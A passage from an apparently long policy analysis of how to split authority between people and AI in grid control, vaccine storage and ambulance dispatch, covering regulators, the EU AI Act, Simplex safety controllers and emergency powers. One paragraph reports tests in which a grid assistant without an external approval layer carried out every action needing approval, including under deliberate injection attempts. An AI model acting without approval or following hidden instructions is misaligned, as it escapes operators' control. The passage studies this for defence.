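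However, the rules don't require a certified person to approve every action, and automatic generation control already works without such approval. A learned controller could apparently take over much of the remaining work as long as certified people stayed on duty with the authority to intervene, though they might have very little to do.

NERC's authority also doesn't cover many of the decisions in the heatwave. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, submitted to the US Energy Department in April 2024, explains that the bulk power system NERC regulates excludes local distribution equipment. Local companies usually choose which streets lose power, and NERC has no authority over vaccine stores or ambulances.

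### What NERC has said about AI

The same submission is favourable to AI. It lists economic dispatch, voltage control and load-frequency control among the tasks that AI could improve, and suggests that AI could take over the adjustment of protection settings from people. NERC called this view preliminary, and the evidence for it was thin. One source for the list was a set of slides from 2016, and NERC acknowledged that it had also reviewed some AI-generated material.

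NERC suggested that AI tools would let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. This could help companies that can't find enough skilled staff, but it carries the risk Bainbridge described, that newer staff never learn to work without the tools. Passing a certification exam doesn't show that they could run the grid during a software failure.

NERC published a white paper on AI in real-time operations in November 2024, but white papers don't create enforceable duties, and there seems to be no NERC standard written specifically for AI. Two years later, Howard Gugel, a NERC senior vice president, became co-chair of a forum on AI and electricity run by EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry. Riley's *EPRI unveils AI-Power Exchange for high-level stakeholders* reports that Gugel welcomes AI's potential to improve operators' awareness of the grid, but says it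 raises questions about data quality, workforce skills and operational risk. He also looks forward to the forum's work on "appropriate controls", which suggests that NERC and the industry are still working out what those controls should be.

### New York and Connecticut

Some state officials are first trying to find out what AI utilities already use. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. The order applies to gas, water and electricity companies, according to a caption in Walton (2026), *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*. The commission will review how each company uses AI and what type it uses, such as machine learning or generative AI, and then consider what further rules are needed.

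WXXI News reports that utilities increasingly use AI to inspect equipment, model power cuts and serve customers. These uses fall far short of AI running the grid, but regulators will find it easier to track growing dependence if they have a record from before it became serious. The first reports are due within 60 days of the order, or by about 16 November 2026. There seems to be no news coverage of any filing so far, and it is unclear how much of the reports will be public.

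In October 2026 Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator to open a similar review. Keller (2026) reports in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* that they cited statements by the utilities Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. Tong and Coleman want details of each AI system, the rules for using it and the level of human oversight, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*.

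Their request also covers outside suppliers. The answers could show whether several utilities depend on the same company and could therefore fail from the same cause. But the request is only a petition, so utilities would not have to answer unless the regulator acted on it.

### Advice on industrial AI and China's energy policy

In December 2025, the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, with partners in several other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor and control physical processes, such as the flow of power through a substation. The agencies advise infrastructure operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it, set clear rules for its use, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also warn against using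 language models for safety decisions and against letting staff lose their manual skills.

This advice covers more of the problem than Article 14 does, because it addresses whether people can still do the job without the AI. But it isn't binding, so ignoring it wouldn't in itself break any law, though an operator might find that awkward to explain after an accident.

China's energy policy puts more emphasis on adoption. In September 2025 its economic planning agency and energy administration set a goal of at least five specialised large models in extensive use across industries such as power grids, coal and oil by 2027, along with at least ten demonstration projects. A state-owned grid company with such targets has a reason to delegate sooner. The targets don't show how much authority the models will have, since a model that writes maintenance reports could count towards them as well as one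 that sends orders to power plants.

### One system under several sets of rules

A single system for the heatwave would bring these rules together in a way they don't seem designed for. In Europe, its ambulance work would make it high-risk. The Act's duties apply to an AI system and not to each decision, so the supplier would probably have to make the whole system open to oversight, including the parts that handled electricity and vaccines. The supplier could try to avoid this by selling the parts as separate systems.

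Even then, the rules wouldn't make anyone responsible for settling conflicts between services. If a power cut slows the ambulances, the employers of the ambulance supervisor and the grid engineer may both have met their duties, even though nobody agreed to the trade-off. The supplier must consider foreseeable risks to health, and a careful supplier would include this one, but the Act doesn't require a public body to decide how the system should weigh one service against another.

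The EU's 2022 directive on critical infrastructure comes closest to addressing links between services. It covers 11 sectors, including energy and health, and requires governments and the operators they designate as critical to assess how sectors depend on one another. But its purpose is to keep services running, and it has no rule about who may control several of them through one AI system.

The rules also require much less testing of human oversight than of equipment and staff. Under NERC's standards, grid operators must check at least once that their staff can perform each important real-time task, and many must train them for emergencies on a simulator. Every year they must run their backup arrangements for at least two hours to show that they could manage without the main control centre. But a backup site that runs the same AI could pass this test even if its staff could not manage without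 the AI.

In Europe, suppliers must test high-risk systems, but for infrastructure and emergency dispatch they normally certify their own compliance. Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight to be effective, and a regulator could argue that a supervisor who can check only 3% of a system's decisions doesn't meet that standard. But the Act doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch, or explicitly require anyone to measure how many they catch. Technical standards could fill some of this gap. An international specification from 2024, cited by Sharma and Pursiainen, covers handing control to a person and verifying that a system is controllable, but compliance is voluntary.

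## How can authority be divided between people and AI?

A government can give AI different amounts of authority for different decisions. Researchers have tested AI that advises engineers and AI that acts within fixed limits, though mostly in simulations. There is much less evidence for emergency powers that expire. Technical tests cannot determine whose electricity supply matters most.

### The AI advises and a person acts

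In the most cautious arrangement, software proposes an action and a person must approve it or carry it out. GridOptions, the Dutch control-room tool, only offers engineers options. People can overrule the system, and they keep their skills as long as they actually make the choices themselves. This is slower, and the service has to pay for enough staff to check the proposals.

Whether a person can meaningfully approve an AI's advice depends on the time available. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues) defines the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect at 17:20 and a power plant needs 12 minutes to change its output. The engineer has to decide by 17:08. If the software gives its advice at 17:05 and checking it properly takes ten minutes, the engineer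 must either approve it unchecked or miss the deadline.

The software must also be unable to act without approval. Telling a language-model agent to wait isn't enough, because it may ignore the instruction or follow another one hidden in the data it reads. Mylonas and colleagues put a layer of ordinary software between the language model and the tools of their Greek grid assistant. Each approval works only once, for one user and one exact action. In 1,416 test runs with four language models, including deliberate attempts to trick them, no action that needed approval happened without it. Without the layer, the same model carried out all 45 requests that needed approval. The layer's checks took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

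This is good evidence for enforcing approval outside the model, but it doesn't show how well people would judge what they approve. In about 3.5% of ordinary requests in the main test, the assistant picked the wrong data or settings, such as a solar forecast instead of a wind forecast. The answer showed which data it came from, so an engineer could spot the mistake, but people often approve things without reading them closely. Mylonas and colleagues have not yet tested whether engineers would notice.

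### The AI acts inside fixed limits

Control engineers have a standard way to let a machine act alone without trusting it completely. They call it the Simplex design, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes it as widely adopted in control applications. It has three parts:

- an advanced controller, often a neural network, which performs well but which nobody has proved safe;
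- a baseline controller, which performs less well but which engineers have proved safe under stated assumptions;
- a decision module, which hands control to the baseline controller while it can still keep the equipment safe.

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied the design to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The controllers had to keep the solar panels' output voltage within 3% of 480 volts, so the upper limit was 494.4 volts. The safety proof uses a number, *h*, calculated from the microgrid's state. As long as *h* is above zero, the baseline controller can still keep the voltage within its limits.

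Suppose the neural network tries to raise the voltage:

1. It proposes a new setting, as it does every 3.2 milliseconds.
2. The decision module predicts what *h* would be one step later, then subtracts the largest error that the prediction could contain.
3. If the result is above zero, and the microgrid is well inside the range of conditions that the calculation covers, the new setting takes effect.
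4. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over and adjusts the voltage by a fixed formula.
5. The neural network gets control back once *h* is high enough to stay above zero for several more steps.

The last step was added later. In the traditional design, the baseline controller stayed in charge permanently after a switch, according to *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019).

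Nobody could approve a new setting every 3.2 milliseconds, so people control this system in advance by choosing the voltage limits and checking the proof. They also keep the baseline controller, which needs no AI, as a fallback for that one task. They don't learn why the neural network chose a setting.

Damare and colleagues tested the switch with a faulty controller that kept raising the voltage. On average, the baseline controller took over at 492.1 volts, about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have passed the limit. The system loses efficiency only while the baseline controller is in charge. With only the solar panels connected, the baseline controller took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target, compared with 68 for the neural network. In the 100 ordinary runs that compared the two, the neural network never triggered a switch.

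The proof depends on the accuracy of the microgrid's mathematical model, and it covers the voltage of only one device. An ambulance service could fall back on a simple rule such as "send the nearest free crew", but nobody can prove that rule safe, because physical equations don't describe emergency calls as they do voltage. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof of the baseline controller. Their examples were groups of robots and F-16 aircraft, where software can predict a collision much more easily than it could predict which patient will deteriorate.

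Larger grids are also difficult to control. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tests software that simulates each proposed action one step ahead and replaces any that would overload a line. On a small simulated grid, a learned controller lasted an average of 164 of 200 steps without this check and 188 with it. Some runs with the check therefore still ended early, although Malik describes the safety limits as guaranteed. Because the check looks only one step ahead, an action can pass it and still leave the grid with no good options an hour later. The paper is a single-author preprint, and its comparison covers only 30 runs.

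In 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement-learning controller run part of a chemical plant for 35 days, while separate safety equipment could still shut it down. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, describes a weaker safeguard that some electricity companies use. Their "watchdog" programs raise an alert when an AI tool's data or processing time looks abnormal. RAND found that AI players did less damage when they could make only small changes, which is another reason to limit the size of each action.

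### Separate systems share information

The grid operator, the medicines agency and the ambulance service could each run their own AI and share needs and forecasts, but none could give orders to the others. In the heatwave, the vaccine store might report at half past four that its generator has fuel for one hour and its stock would take 45 minutes to move. The grid operator's system might reply that North district has a 60% chance of losing power at five. An engineer could then choose another district for the outage, or the agency could start loading vans.

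Linking separate systems for each service keeps more human control than a single system would. Each service sets its own goals, can overrule or replace its own software, and can carry on if the connection fails.

The services lose the ability to make one of them accept a cost for another's benefit. If the grid operator could save $50,000 worth of vaccines by buying $5,000 of extra electricity, its own accounts would show only the expense. Agreements made in advance, including payments between agencies, could solve some of these problems. The 5% saving Cicala found from central electricity markets roughly indicates how much voluntary trade can miss, but nobody has a comparable figure for exchanges between different services.

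Somebody also has to settle disputes. Mussi and colleagues report that when several grid operators have to coordinate, existing rules name a lead operator in advance, for example by geographic area. A region with only one fuel tanker could likewise name in advance the official who decides whether the hospital or the vaccine store gets it.

Some savings don't require authority over other services. A RAND article describes a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe. In the model, AI that adjusted heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moved demand to cheaper hours had little effect on prices, and automatic control of wind-farm turbines saved almost nothing.

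Sharing information helps only if the recipient acts on it. Phone calls between companies kept some gas facilities running during the Texas storm, but in Ohio in 2003, engineers discounted correct warnings. A shared system should therefore require a reply to each urgent message and alert a supervisor if none arrives. Both cases involved people on telephones, so they don't show how well AI systems would judge each other's messages.

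### The AI acts alone only in emergencies

A government could keep people in charge on ordinary days and let AI act alone only in defined emergencies. Automatic load shedding is a narrow, non-AI version of this arrangement.

A broader version would need a written trigger, a list of permitted actions, an expiry time and a later review. For example, an ambulance system might send crews without human approval when more than 50 urgent callers have waited over ten minutes. It could not change hospital admissions, and its authority would end after two hours unless a named official renewed it. Independent reviewers would examine its decisions within a month. The trigger should rely on measurements that the AI can't influence, because otherwise the system could in effect choose when to act without permission.

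False alarms could be common even with a good trigger. If a real emergency happens once in five years and the trigger misfires on one day in a thousand, a year will average 0.2 real activations and 0.37 false ones, so nearly two-thirds of activations will be false alarms. Requiring two independent measurements would reduce false alarms but might delay the response to a real emergency.

If the AI's authority expired after two hours and it stopped without warning, dispatchers might not know where the crews were. It should warn them beforehand and give them an up-to-date list of crews and calls. Dispatch could then follow a simple rule, such as sending the nearest free crew, until a person confirms that they have taken over.

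The main objection is that AI systems have less training data on emergencies than on normal operations. Sharma and Pursiainen want people in command during crises because systems trained on past data may behave unpredictably in new situations. But they also note that stress and too much information impair human judgement, so putting people in charge of every crisis isn't necessarily safer. It seems reasonable to let AI act alone in emergencies that a few measurements can identify and staff can rehearse, such as a sudden drop in frequency, but not in events that nobody foresaw.

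If an AI receives powers only during emergencies and those powers then expire, people keep all their authority on ordinary days and stay in practice, but they lose whatever the AI could have saved between emergencies. The argument for expiring powers rests on this reasoning and on the record of simple relays, not on trials of learned systems with a time limit.

### People set the priorities and the AI carries them out

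People can also decide in advance what the AI should protect first and leave individual decisions to it. Mussi and colleagues describe a version that railway operators are exploring, in which software detects delays, reschedules trains and carries out the changes itself. Supervisors review the results and adjust the criteria for which trains get priority.

Electricity raises harder choices. Suppose a grid operator has to cut 100 MW and can do so by disconnecting either of two districts. District A has 60,000 homes. District B has 20,000 homes and a dialysis clinic, where machines clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. If each home counts as 1 and the clinic counts as *w*, the harm is:

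- 60,000 for cutting off A;
- 20,000 + *w* for cutting off B.

An optimiser chooses the smaller number, so it cuts off B if *w* is below 40,000 and A if *w* is above 40,000. If the clinic is treating 40 patients that afternoon, the choice changes when each patient is weighted the same as 1,000 homes.

Optimisation can't supply *w*, because how many homes should go without power to protect one patient is a moral question. Better data would help with the factual part of the problem. For example, if the clinic's generator has a 90% chance of working, the expected harm to the clinic is only 0.1*w*, so the optimiser cuts off B unless *w* is above 400,000. The length of the power cut also matters, because a cut of an hour may only delay treatment, while one of several days could kill. Past decisions don't settle the moral question either. If engineers once protected B, their choice implied that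 *w* was above 40,000 but not how far above, and they may have been wrong.

What the optimiser counts can matter more than the weights. Suppose one home in 1,000 has a patient who depends on electrical medical equipment, which makes 60 in A and 20 in B. If every patient, at home or in the clinic, adds *v* to the harm, the totals are:

- 60,000 + 60*v* for cutting off A;
- 20,000 + 20*v* + 40*v* = 20,000 + 60*v* for cutting off B.

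The optimiser now cuts off B no matter how large *v* is, because both districts have 60 patients. People debating only the clinic would have overlooked the patients at home.

Even a widely accepted principle leaves such choices open. Californian electricity companies sometimes switch off power lines in dry, windy weather to prevent wildfires. Stewart and colleagues argue that AI should follow the same principle, that a temporary loss of power is better than a wildfire, severe injury or death. The principle is sensible, but power cuts can also kill people, as they did during the Texas storm.

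Engineers can estimate how long a power cut will last, and doctors can explain what a missed treatment does, but neither they nor software suppliers have a mandate to decide how much risk one group should bear for another. That decision should probably fall to an elected body or a regulator that answers to it. The elected body or regulator could set a range for each weight the AI system uses, after public consultation, and let the operator choose within it. Since politicians may favour their own districts and most voters don't need dialysis, courts should be able to review these decisions. The elected body could also add a fixed rule, such as a maximum number of hours without power for any district, even if this made the total harm slightly larger.

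People who could lose power need to be able to challenge the weights and the facts. Before each summer, the operator could publish the weights and a simulation that applies them to the previous year's heatwave, showing residents which districts would have lost power and for how long. To avoid helping attackers, the operator could list types of site without their addresses. The simulation might also reveal unintended effects. RAND warns, for example, that AI might divert electricity from older, less efficient homes if that improved the grid's performance.

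During a power cut there is no time to debate the optimiser's weights, but a clinic must be able to report that its generator has failed. Afterwards, an independent reviewer could rerun the decision with other weights. If the same district loses power under every reasonable set of weights, the reviewer should check the facts and what the optimiser counted. If the result changes, any complaint should go to the body that set the weights.

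This arrangement protects people's control over goals, but they could still be unable to understand, stop or replace the system. It also gives up some efficiency, since the weights a parliament assigns to competing goals won't suit all conditions months later.

### Testing before giving AI more authority

In shadow operation, the AI receives live data and records what it would do while people run the service as usual. Stewart and colleagues recommend running grid AI this way for some months, then having people approve its actions, and only then letting it act automatically for specific functions. The standard for moving to the next stage could be, for example, 99% correct recommendations. For a system that makes 1,000 decisions an hour, that would still allow ten errors an hour. A four-month trial also has only about a 6% chance of including an event that happens once in five years, so the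 operator should also test the AI on records of past emergencies. Even then, nobody can observe how the grid or the ambulance crews would have responded to decisions that were never carried out.

RAND proposes testing AI in regulatory sandboxes, which are limited trials of new products under a regulator's supervision, before companies use it on the grid. Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, opened a sandbox for other innovations in 2017. RAND also wants power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system. Some risks appear only when many companies use AI, as in RAND's simulation, so a trial with one company could still miss them.

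Consequence-based assessment starts with what would happen if the AI failed or somebody tampered with it. Stewart and colleagues consider the size and length of the resulting power cut, the danger to people, the cost, and whether staff could still work out what the system was doing. They rank AI that predicts when equipment will need maintenance as the lowest risk and autonomous grid control as the highest. They also rank the risk of doing without AI as high for fault detection but only moderate for autonomous grid control. On these rankings, fault detection is a better place to start than autonomous control.

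The researchers based the rankings on their own judgement, and they warn that the same tool could be riskier in another company. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) turns the approach into five steps for grid companies, starting with the problem a company wants to solve and ending with the safeguards it needs. Companies can already use the workbook, but that doesn't show that it prevents failures. It covers only electricity, so a single system for power, medical supply and emergency response would need a wider assessment that included patients and ambulances.

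A timed drill with the AI switched off directly tests whether staff can take over, but such drills are still mainly a proposal. Staff could begin on a simulator, then run the real service without AI on a quiet night, and eventually for 72 hours. Observers would measure how long staff took to gain stable control and how many mistakes they made. If dispatchers needed 20 minutes to take over but callers could safely wait only two, the service should reduce the AI's authority until they could take over faster.

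Drills should include ordinary night staff as well as the most experienced people. A few successes aren't enough, since a team that passes all ten drills could still have a true failure rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Testing one service at a time is safer, but a region that plans to use a single system for all three also needs to know whether they could manage without it at once, and the safest way to find out is in a simulator.

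### Choosing an arrangement for each decision

The best arrangement depends on how quickly a decision must be made, whether people can reverse it and how much they disagree about the values involved. Many decisions need a combination of arrangements, as these examples from the heatwave show.

| Decision | Time available | Can people reverse it? | Dispute over values | Suitable arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
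| Adjust the voltage of solar panels | Milliseconds | Usually | Low | AI acts inside fixed limits, with a verified controller ready to take over |
| Cut off customers as the frequency collapses | Seconds | They can restore power, but not undo every harm | High over who loses power | Automatic action only in this emergency, using circuits that people chose beforehand |
| Send an ambulance | Seconds | Yes, while it is on the road | Low normally, high when crews run short | AI acts inside fixed limits and follows priorities that people set |
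| Change power plants' output for the evening | Minutes to hours | Usually | Low | AI advises, or acts inside fixed limits after successful trials |
| Choose which district loses power at five o'clock | About half an hour | They can restore power, but not undo every harm | High | AI compares the options using public priorities, and a person chooses |
| Move vaccines before a power cut | About an hour | Not if the vaccines spoil | Low | Separate systems share forecasts, and a person approves the move |
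| Divide scarce intravenous fluids among hospitals | Hours to days | Only until hospitals use them | High | AI advises using public priorities, and health officials decide |
| Set the clinic's weight against homes | Months | Yes, for future power cuts | Very high | People decide, and AI only shows the effects of each choice |
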